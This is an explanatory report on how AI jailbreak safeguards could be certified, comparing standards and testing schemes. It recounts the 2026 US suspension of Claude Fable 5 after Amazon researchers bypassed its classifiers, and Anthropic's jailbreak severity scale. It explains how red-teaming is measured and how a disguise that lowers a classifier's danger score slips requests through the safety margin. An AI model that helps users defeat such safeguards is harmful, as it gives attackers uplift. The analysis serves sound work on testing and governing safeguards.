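An attacker can try to pass a remote identity check with an *injection attack*, which feeds a recorded or computer-generated video into the software as if the camera had just captured it. The laboratory makes all 2,100 of its attempts in front of the camera, so their success rate doesn't show how well the software resists injection. The FIDO Alliance requires the maker to document its protections against injection and the laboratory to check that documentation, although later versions of the requirements may add attempted attacks.

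This gap has become more important as fraud has moved online. Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance* quotes an industry specialist who calls the detection of masks and photographs "fairly mature" and describes injection as the industry's main fear in 2026. But Schuckers (2025), a biometrics researcher who has worked on the FIDO tests, calls detecting masks and photographs "still not a solved problem". The limits of 7% and 15% suggest that the requirements were written on the same assumption.

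Laboratories have begun to test injection separately. In June 2026 iBeta launched a service based on a European specification, with three levels of attack, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). An ISO standard is due in 2027. Until a product has also been tested this way, its certificate covers one route into the system but not injection.

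### From faces to language

A laboratory could test a language model's safeguards in the same way. It could choose 14 kinds of jailbreak, some of them tailored to the product, make 150 attempts with each and certify any product that kept errors below a set limit. The certificate would state the attackers' skill, the number of attempts and the tolerated error, which is more than most public claims about safeguards include.

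The result would mean less than it does for faces, though. Success in a biometric test is clear because the person at the sensor either is the account holder or isn't. Whether an answer gives real help with a weapon is a matter of judgement, and FAR.AI's automatic grader missed many successful biology jailbreaks. The range of attacks is also harder to cover, because a language model can produce thousands of new wordings of a request. Fake fingers come in many materials, and the FIDO rules count each new recipe as a separate type, but someone has to make each one by hand.

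The biggest difference is that one successful attack on an AI model can do more harm than one on a face recognition system. A mask of one person's face unlocks only that person's phone, and the phone asks for a PIN after a few failures, whereas a text jailbreak works for anyone who copies it. A bank can estimate the cost of a fraud rate and decide to accept it, but no official would accept a 7% success rate for requests to help build a chemical weapon.

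Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* (2025) quotes a specialist who says that biometric testers ask how likely an attack is to work, whereas people in computer security ask "did I get in or not?" The biometric approach, which FIDO uses, seems well suited to a shop's chatbot that customers try to talk into refunds, because the losses are small and many people try. For a universal jailbreak that unlocks help with weapons, the yes-or-no question is better.

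### Certified management

The best-known certificate for AI companies is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. It covers *management systems*, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation runs its AI work. An auditor checks that the company assesses its risks, assigns people to deal with them, keeps records and reviews the results. Guidance in an annex lists threats to consider, such as data poisoning and model theft. Certification doesn't involve attacking a product or require it to withstand any particular attack, and the standard has no levels.

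Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certificate. The next month, four participants in its public challenge got past a version of its classifiers. The two events are consistent because the auditors had examined how the company manages its work, while the participants had attacked one of its products. The certificate is not evidence of how hard a safeguard is to bypass, but it has some indirect value, because a company with good routines will probably find and fix jailbreaks sooner than one without them.

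### Lists of security controls

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, sets requirements for AI products and the companies that build and run them. It took effect as a European standard in December 2025, and national bodies had until the end of September 2026 to adopt it.

One of its provisions, which sounds close to what the US officials wanted, requires developers and operators to make sure that their products are "designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks". If this were read literally, a single successful jailbreak would put a developer in breach. A later provision makes that reading implausible by telling companies to recognise that a higher level of risk "will remain in AI systems" despite their controls. The standard doesn't specify which attacks a system must withstand,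 or how often, so the two provisions remain unreconciled.

Its rules on testing leave the same question open. Developers must test every model as part of a security assessment before release. The rules recommend, but don't require, that developers use independent testers and that they treat a major update as a new model and test it again. The rules set no minimum number of attempts, no maximum success rate and no levels. When developers find a threat that they can't resolve, they must tell the companies that run the system, which must tell the users.

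An auditor certifying compliance would need to know what evidence is enough. ETSI has left that to a separate guide, TS 104 216, which was still in development in January 2026 according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. When ETSI (2026) announced the main standard that month, it used the word "guarantees" for a "mature, structured and lifecycle-based set of baseline security requirements", but it did not promise that a system meeting them would resist attack.

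NIST is taking a more flexible approach. It already publishes a large catalogue of security controls for US government computers, such as limits on who may access what. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes a project to select and adapt those controls for different uses of AI. The project's title included "Securing AI Systems" until October 2026, when NIST changed it to comply with an executive order that replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government usage.

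The new name makes the project sound further along than it is. In an outline for a workshop, NIST (2026) planned to publish the first two volumes as drafts by the middle of the year and to finish all five in 2027. In October the project page still listed only a concept paper and that outline. The outline covers AI that makes predictions, and its two examples are a system that forecasts machine failures and one that screens job applicants. Later volumes are to cover generative models, AI agents and AI developers. NIST (2025) notes that the volume for developers may draw on the agency's draft guidance on misuse.

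The outline lists penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system, as a control that NIST may include, but doesn't yet describe how to carry out the tests or what counts as passing. It gives more detail on quality metrics, which can include benchmarks for "resilience against known attack types". Organisations are not expected to deploy a model that fails the metrics, but each organisation sets its own, so it could comply by meeting an easy target. The overlays aren't meant as a certificate, since NIST invites organisations to use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as suit them.

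### Schemes that include attacks

A European draft standard goes further on testing. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), numbered prEN 18282 and from CEN and CENELEC, two of the European Union's official standards bodies, covers the cybersecurity of AI systems that EU law defines as "high-risk". For most of the main kinds of attack, it has separate clauses on prevention, detection, response, resolution and containment. It also has clauses on adversarial testing, red-teaming, what testers should assume the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. It doesn't grade systems by level.

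According to its introduction, the draft describes measures for "appropriate cybersecurity resilience" and "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". A provider that can't reasonably apply a technique may use another and justify the choice in its documentation.

The draft is also an awkward fit for jailbreaks. It aims at resilience against "unauthorized third parties", but a person who jailbreaks a hosted model is usually a customer with a valid account. It does define *direct prompt injection*, in which an attacker types instructions that make the system act contrary to its intended use, broadly enough to include many jailbreaks. However, the clause on threats to generative models is only about a page long, in a document of more than 50 pages.

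The draft appeared in May 2026, and its public enquiry ends on 15 July, according to the German standards institute's listing, *Artificial intelligence* (DIN, 2026). To speed up overdue AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the usual final vote if the enquiry goes well and to deal with comments in the next version. A standard adopted this way may therefore come into use with known objections unanswered.

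MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that publishes AI benchmarks, measures resistance to jailbreaks directly. It released version 0.5 of its AILuminate jailbreak benchmark in October 2025. The testers give a model hazardous requests in plain form, then repeat them using known jailbreak methods. They report the drop in the share of safe answers as the "resilience gap", which averaged about 20 percentage points across 39 text models.

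The gap is useful for comparing models but can mislead when read alone. A model that answers every hazardous request has a gap of zero, because a jailbreak can't make it worse. A buyer therefore needs the score under attack as well as the gap. Like FAR.AI's leaderboard, the benchmark measures resistance to known attack methods, not to new ones a patient attacker could find.

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for such agents. Auditors check a company's controls for security, safety, reliability and several other subjects, and outside testers attack the product with adversarial inputs, including prompt injections. The certificate lasts a year, with new tests at least every quarter. AIUC-1 has no grades for the strength of the attacker.

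Quarterly testing suits AI products much better than a five-year certificate with one examination at the start. The link with insurance could also discourage lax certification, since insurers pay when a badly protected agent fails. But a young company that needs customers has a reason not to fail many of them. Publishing the number of attempted bypasses and the share that succeeded would let outsiders judge which incentive is stronger.

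| Scheme | What an examiner assesses | Role of attack tests | Graded levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO biometrics | One version of a sensor or face-checking service | 2,100 attempts, with published limits | Yes, for attacks and for certificates |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the organisation manages its AI work | None required | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security measures over a system's life | Required, without a pass mark | No |
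| NIST overlays (in preparation) | Nothing as yet; organisations choose controls | Penetration testing proposed; each organisation sets its own metrics | No |
| prEN 18282 (draft) | Measures and tests for high-risk systems | Part of the draft, with acceptance criteria | No |
| MLCommons jailbreak benchmark | A model's answers with and without jailbreaks | The whole assessment | No; it reports a score |
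| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the company's controls | Repeated at least quarterly | No |

### From hours of effort to an estimate of risk

None of these schemes for AI connects a test result to the harm the safeguard is supposed to prevent. If an expert needs 30 hours to find a bypass, an official still has to decide whether 30 hours is enough. A *safety case* is meant to answer that question. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs have long asked for safety cases.

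The UK AI Security Institute set out how to build such an argument in *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025). A developer first states what the safeguards must achieve, including which attackers and kinds of misuse they must stop. It then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence on whether they are sufficient, plans how to reassess them after release, and explains why all this justifies the conclusion. Stating the requirements first is sensible because a developer that writes them after seeing the results can always choose ones that it meets.

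*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that hires red-teamers to pose as people seeking dangerous help and measures how much effort they need to get their questions answered. The developer enters the result into an "uplift model", which estimates how many people would attempt the harmful act, how long they would persist and how likely they would be to succeed.

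To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose 100 people a year each spend up to six months trying to make a certain weapon. Without AI, 1% succeed. With an AI assistant that answers every question, 4% do. If getting past the safeguards takes most of the six months, the assistant helps little and the rate is 1.2%. The assistant then adds 0.2 successful attempts a year instead of 3. An official can compare that figure with a limit, which isn't possible with a bypass time such as "30 hours".

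The method also gives an estimate of the risk from slow repairs. Suppose someone publishes a universal jailbreak and the developer takes a month to fix it. If the risk builds up evenly over the year, the assistant adds attacks at a rate of 3 a year during that month and 0.2 a year during the other eleven. The average is about 0.43, more than double the rate without the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues therefore have their developer keep red-teaming after release and update the estimate as results come in, so that it can act before much risk accumulates.

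Most of the uncertainty comes from outside the red-teaming. A developer can measure how long a bypass takes, but nobody can observe how many people would attempt a biological attack, or how many more would succeed with good advice. If the true number of attempts is ten times the estimate, the risk is also ten times the estimate. Paid testers may also be more skilled than the typical attacker, or less determined. The final risk figure is best used to compare options and find which assumption matters most. A certifier could check the tests and the arithmetic, but could hardly vouch for the estimate of how many people would attempt an attack.

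### Levels named after attackers

A scheme can instead grade protection by the strongest attacker it should stop, rather than by the amount of harm. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, does this for the theft of model weights. It defines five classes of attack operation and a security level for each.

| Security level | Should probably stop | Approximate resources of the attacker |
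|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

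These levels rate how well a developer protects its model weights from theft, not how well the model resists jailbreaks. A developer could reach level 4, with its weights safe from almost everyone, while its public chatbot gave dangerous answers to anyone who used a well-known jailbreak. Theft still matters to certifying safeguards, because any claim about hosted classifiers assumes that nobody steals the weights.

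Someone could write similar levels for jailbreaks. The lowest might cover a curious user who spends an afternoon trying published methods, and a higher one a team of experts with their own software and several months. Such levels would be useful mainly because the people who need the safeguard usually think in these terms. A hospital buying a chatbot worries about bored or malicious users, while a government worries about terrorists and foreign agencies. "Resists a lone expert for a week" would be much more useful to either than "secure" or a benchmark percentage. A level defined by the attacker also doesn't specify the attack method, so a developer couldn't pass by blocking a fixed list of tricks.

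The lower levels would be fairly easy to test, since an evaluator can hire one expert for a week. But no laboratory can employ 1,000 people for several years to test whether a system meets level 5, so certification at that level would have to rely on expert judgement and a list of protective measures. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach level 5.

### How levels age

One objection to attacker levels is that attackers can now use AI. If a model can do a week of an expert's work in an afternoon, an amateur with a subscription may belong in level 2 or 3, and a system that was safe from amateurs last year may no longer be. The UK institute's automated method for finding universal jailbreaks is already a step in this direction.

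Biometric certification has changed in a similar way. A convincing video of a stranger's face moving and blinking used to take some effort to make, and the FIDO Alliance still lists such videos under Level B. In 2023 it added deepfakes to the tests, and videos that a cheap tool makes from a single photograph now count as Level A, the level for attacks a layperson could carry out in a day. Under its requirements, the ratings may change as knowledge of the attacks spreads. FIDO has also changed the pass marks. A 2018 draft allowed almost half of the attempts to succeed for the worst types of attack. The limit fell to 7% in 2020, and FIDO added the 15% tier a year later.

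How well a certification level holds up over time depends on how it is defined. If it is defined by a list of attacks, a product can keep passing after real attackers have switched to other methods. If it is defined by a type of attacker, such as a layman with one day and the best AI tools on public sale, the definition keeps its meaning, but the product must qualify again whenever the tools improve. Test results given in hours also go out of date as tools improve, so the objection that levels go out of date is a stronger argument for short-lived certificates and frequent retests than for abandoning levels. The drawback for developers is that a product may drop a level with no change to its code because someone else released a better model.

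## The US government's demand over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government had to decide whether the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were good enough, and no certification scheme had a pass mark it could use. Officials reportedly asked Anthropic for guardrails that nobody could circumvent. Eighteen days after restricting the model, the government let the model return with a new filter that stopped one known bypass technique more than 99% of the time.

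### Release and withdrawal

On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. It let developers voluntarily submit their most capable models for government review before release. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a commentary critical of what followed, notes that the White House had expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. The order also set up a clearinghouse through which agencies deal with software vulnerabilities.

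A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the public. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*, more than 1,000 hours of red-teaming and bug bounties had turned up no universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with one for every 333 hours of similar work. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

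Within days, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots of an apparent bypass. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a true jailbreak of its safety systems, which would have to provide meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. That definition covers far fewer bypasses than a standard of "nobody can circumvent the guardrails" would.

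A report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, had far greater consequences. Amazon's researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the government learned of the report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter barred the company from giving any foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, access to either model without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

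### Two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, publicly defended the order. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. On this view, only the safeguards kept the public from accessing Mythos's hacking ability, and they had failed.

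Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed no such ability. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* described the findings as a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model.

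Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report without pay at Anthropic's request. She told The Atlantic that it showed experts asking for help to find and patch bugs, and that this was "the model working as intended" (quoted in Willison, 2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

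Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence that the results in Amazon's report would help an attacker little, since a free model would have given the same results. It is weaker evidence of what else the same technique might have unlocked. Anthropic says the technique exposed no Mythos-level ability, but an official could reasonably worry that testers who found one gap in two or three days might soon find a more serious one.

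### What the safety margin does

Anthropic called the bypass a borderline case. That argument depends on the safety margin, which consists of the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. Suppose a classifier scores the danger of every request from 0 to 100, and harmful requests score above 70. If the developer blocks everything above 40 instead of everything above 70, the requests between 40 and 70 form the safety margin.

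Suppose an attacker finds a disguise that lowers any request's score by 20 points. A request for ransomware drops from 80 to 60, which would have got it past the higher threshold, but the lower one still blocks it. A request to look for simple flaws in a program drops from 50 to 30 and gets through. The bypass is real, but it unlocks only things the developer considered probably harmless. These scores are invented, and a better disguise could cross the whole margin. Anthropic says it made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch, and many users complained.

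A wide margin therefore makes a demand for no bypasses harder to meet, because blocking more harmless requests creates more ways to get a blocked request through. A less cautious company whose classifiers allowed routine bug-hunting would have had no safeguard there for Amazon to bypass.

Whether the whole of Amazon's finding fell inside the margin is less clear. In July, Anthropic published the four categories its cybersecurity classifiers use:

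- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- High-risk dual uses, which include writing exploits. Fable 5 should block this work until Anthropic can limit it to people it knows.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. The classifiers allow many of these requests and block many others as part of the margin.
- Benign uses, such as debugging.

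The vulnerabilities in Amazon's report belong in the third category. The exploit demonstration looks more like the second, and Anthropic did not mention it in its statement of 12 June. Weaker models could write the same code, which is a good reason to think the demonstration did little harm, but doesn't show that the classifiers worked as intended.

### Export law as a switch

The government had no statute for recalling an AI model, so it used export law. The Export Administration Regulations cover technical information as well as goods. Under them, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, telling it that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation normally required for a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*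 (2026) says that the bureau sends such letters fairly regularly, mostly about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. A letter covering every foreign national was unprecedented.

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. One covers exports for military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in hostile countries might obtain the models, Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. But he did not explain why the restrictions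 were necessary, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The main legal doubt was whether using Fable 5 is an export. Under the regulations, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A model's weights are plausibly such technology, but users receive only replies to their prompts, not the weights. The bureau had said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January 2026, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought existing law did not adequately cover it.

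The government had possible answers. A foreign laboratory could train its own model on millions of collected replies, a practice known as distillation, so access might eventually give away much of the technology. Rozenshtein also suggests that some replies might themselves count as controlled technology, for instance if they contained what someone needs to develop a controlled hacking tool. That theory would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not block such replies, which the two sides were already disputing.

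A court would have had little opportunity to settle it. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, which judges usually use to examine whether an agency had good reasons. Someone affected can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, a company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The company argued, among other things, that the order went beyond the Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). A judge could have decided that point without considering how well the guardrails worked. The government lifted the controls a week after the company sued, which left little for a judge to vacate.

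A separate dispute shows what fuller review can reveal. Earlier in 2026, the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from dealing with it, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued, and the government had to submit the record behind its decision. The judge called that record "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

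Other agencies had not reviewed the decision on Fable 5. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). A proposal in War on the Rocks would have Congress require an independently validated finding and a written decision before any such restriction could stand, and would let courts review both. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

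### From no bypasses to one filter

On 17 June, five days after the letter, WIRED reported the demand for guardrails that nobody could circumvent. On 9 June, NIST, part of the same Commerce Department, had told developers that no finite set of guardrails could be universally robust. By 17 June, Anthropic's technical staff were meeting officials almost every day.

The government's next letter to the company, dated 26 June, used more modest language. It referred to "significant progress" and to Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It also allowed Mythos 5 to return, but only for organisations on an attached list, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This order makes sense if the worry is who gets access. Nobody can list every dangerous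 prompt, but officials can read a list of names, and a computer can check every login against it.

On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier on the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The outcome differed from every part of the reported demand.

| Part of the claim | Reported demand | When the controls ended |
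|---|---|---|
| Forbidden behaviour | Everything the guardrails should block | The behaviour in Amazon's report |
| Attacker | Anyone | Someone using the reported technique |
| Dangerous requests let through | None | Under 1% of attempts with that technique |
| Harmless requests blocked | Not stated | More than before, with no published limit |
| Period | No end | Not stated; Anthropic promised further tests and reports |

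If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker repeating the technique would need 100 tries on average. Anthropic says the few replies that still get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure doesn't cover new techniques and may not cover variations of the old one. The new classifier also flags more of programmers' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

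When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities. A user whose request is blocked may therefore still get much the same help from the older model. The classifier makes sense if it is meant to keep people from using Fable 5's greater abilities, but it does little to stop them from obtaining the reported results.

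The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the safeguards before the controls ended. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the new version and the old one, whose failure had led to the ban, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Some later accounts, such as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), say CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's announcement does not say this. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. An approval of this kind allows a product back on the market without specifying what attacks it can withstand.

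Anthropic also committed to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to share each new safeguard with them for independent testing, and to tell officials when it learns of a significant jailbreak. A team monitors the jailbreak reporting channels around the clock, and outside researchers can submit their findings through a new programme. None of this makes a bypass impossible, but it should help Anthropic find and close the next one faster.

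The episode is good evidence that officials who had reportedly asked for perfection would settle for much less, but it leaves their reasons unclear. They may have concluded that perfection was impossible, or that Fable 5 was less dangerous than they had feared. They also faced a lawsuit over a doubtful legal theory, and allies who had lost tools for defending their networks. Rozenshtein expected them to want a quick settlement because a long ban could damage confidence in the American AI industry. The outcome also doesn't establish that blocking 99% of attempts with one technique is enough, since the two sides were negotiating over one company's product and published no general threshold.

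The episode also does not show that Fable 5 had unusually weak safeguards. In July, after the repair, FAR.AI reported on its leaderboard that it had found no universal jailbreak for the model. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI proposed a minimum standard for safeguards, made up entirely of defences that some developers already run. An official could check whether a company has those defences much more easily than check that no bypass exists.

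### Scoring a jailbreak

The dispute showed that companies and officials had no shared way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four axes and is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10.

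| Axis | Low or zero | High |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The results match an expert's work or greatly speed it up |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

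The sum of the four scores gives one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of the company's examples. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, and a simple database attack of the kind found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

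Log4Shell, the earlier example, shows how the axes interact. Every scanner now detects the flaw, but it was new in December 2021, and a jailbreak that led a model to it then would have scored high for capability gain. If the technique worked only on Log4Shell, it would have scored zero for breadth, which lowers the total. But assessors may raise the final level above the one set by the total, though they may never lower it. One listed reason for raising it is a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, as Log4Shell was in 2021.

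Today the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain on the CJS scale. A zero means the attacker learns nothing new, and it makes the overall rating CJS-0 even if the technique is public and works on the first try. Under the Common Criteria, by contrast, an easy attack that defeats a product's security claim counts heavily against the product.

If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the bypass that took Fable 5 offline would score at or near zero for capability gain and rank near the bottom of the scale. That result is reasonable in itself, but Anthropic designed the scale after a dispute in which it had an interest. Resilient Cyber objects that people will doubt the credibility of a scale run by the companies whose models it rates, and would prefer a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to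 Fix It* describes the same problem from the side of people who report jailbreaks. Gleave, who wrote it and leads FAR.AI, says that in his experience companies listen but dispute how severe a finding is and decide for themselves when to fix it.

The scale also leaves out where the model is running. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's servers than in a shop's chatbot. CVSS has a similar weakness, and Resilient Cyber notes that the US cybersecurity agency no longer bases federal agencies' repair deadlines on it.

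Measuring capability gain against whatever else is available creates another difficulty. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards, every jailbreak of Fable 5 rates as less severe, even though Fable 5 is no harder to bypass than before. This is the right comparison for an official deciding about one model, because banning it would achieve little while the other remained on sale. But if every company's jailbreaks rate low because the other companies' models are equally easy to misuse, the overall risk could still be serious.

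By November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association to which Anthropic belongs, had proposed a system that rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria closely resemble Anthropic's axes, so the proposal probably grew out of the summer's draft. Developers are still writing the scale for their own products.

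On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. This pause was voluntary, and Anthropic would decide when the filters were good enough, whereas in June it had objected to losing a model over one narrow bypass.

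## What AI and cybersecurity laws require of safeguards

No US law set a level that Anthropic's filters had to reach, so in November the company could decide for itself when they were good enough. Several American and European laws regulate AI safeguards, but they impose different kinds of duty. The earlier example of an e-mail filter that lets through an employee's hint about a lunch in Leeds shows how much this difference matters.

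| Duty | What the filter's maker must do | Does the hint put the maker in breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Publish a truthful account of how it builds and tests the filter | No |
| Take reasonable care | Do what a careful maker would do | Only if a careful maker would have caught such hints |
| Reach an appropriate level of resistance | Make the filter good enough for the risk | Only if missing such hints makes the filter inadequate |
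| Guarantee a result | Let out no message that discloses the merger | Yes |

Officials who want guardrails that nobody can circumvent are asking for a guaranteed result.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Its core provision, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Large developers are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities, its mitigations and its use of outsiders to check whether those mitigations work. With each new model, the company must also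 publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is very similar. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles the same ten subjects. Neither state sets a minimum for how well a safeguard must work.

A company's legal duties therefore depend heavily on what it writes in its own framework. Suppose one developer promises to release a model only after experts have spent 1,000 hours failing to find a universal jailbreak, while another promises only to test its model. The first developer breaks the law if it releases its model after 600 hours, even if the model has no universal jailbreak, while the second complies once it has tested its model, even if an expert can break it in ten minutes. Making voluntary promises binding is useful, but it also gives developers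 a reason to promise less.

California penalizes companies that fail to publish the required documents, make false statements about risk or violate their own framework, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations.

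Both laws also forbid "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. They exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. If Anthropic had declared in June that nobody could get past Fable 5's guardrails to obtain help with a biological weapon, it might have broken California law. It would have struggled to defend the statement as reasonable, because it had also said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

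Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It goes further than the other two by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York's legislators also considered requiring audits, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act omits them. A bill in the New York State Senate would add a yearly check by an outside verifier.

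The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text that one chamber sends to the other, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars audit fees that depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, lists any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor then signs the report, "certifying the results of the audit".

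This certificate covers the company's compliance, and the auditor doesn't have to attack the model. If the developer's framework promised 1,000 hours of red-teaming, the auditor can confirm that the testers worked those hours and that managers read the results. The report would remain accurate even if someone found a universal jailbreak the next day.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind California's approach. Governments know too little about AI risks to write good detailed rules, but waiting could leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions and makes them disclose the evidence, while public bodies check what the companies claim. This is supposed to expose weak safeguards before anyone decides how strong safeguards must be.

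### Which bypasses the state laws cover

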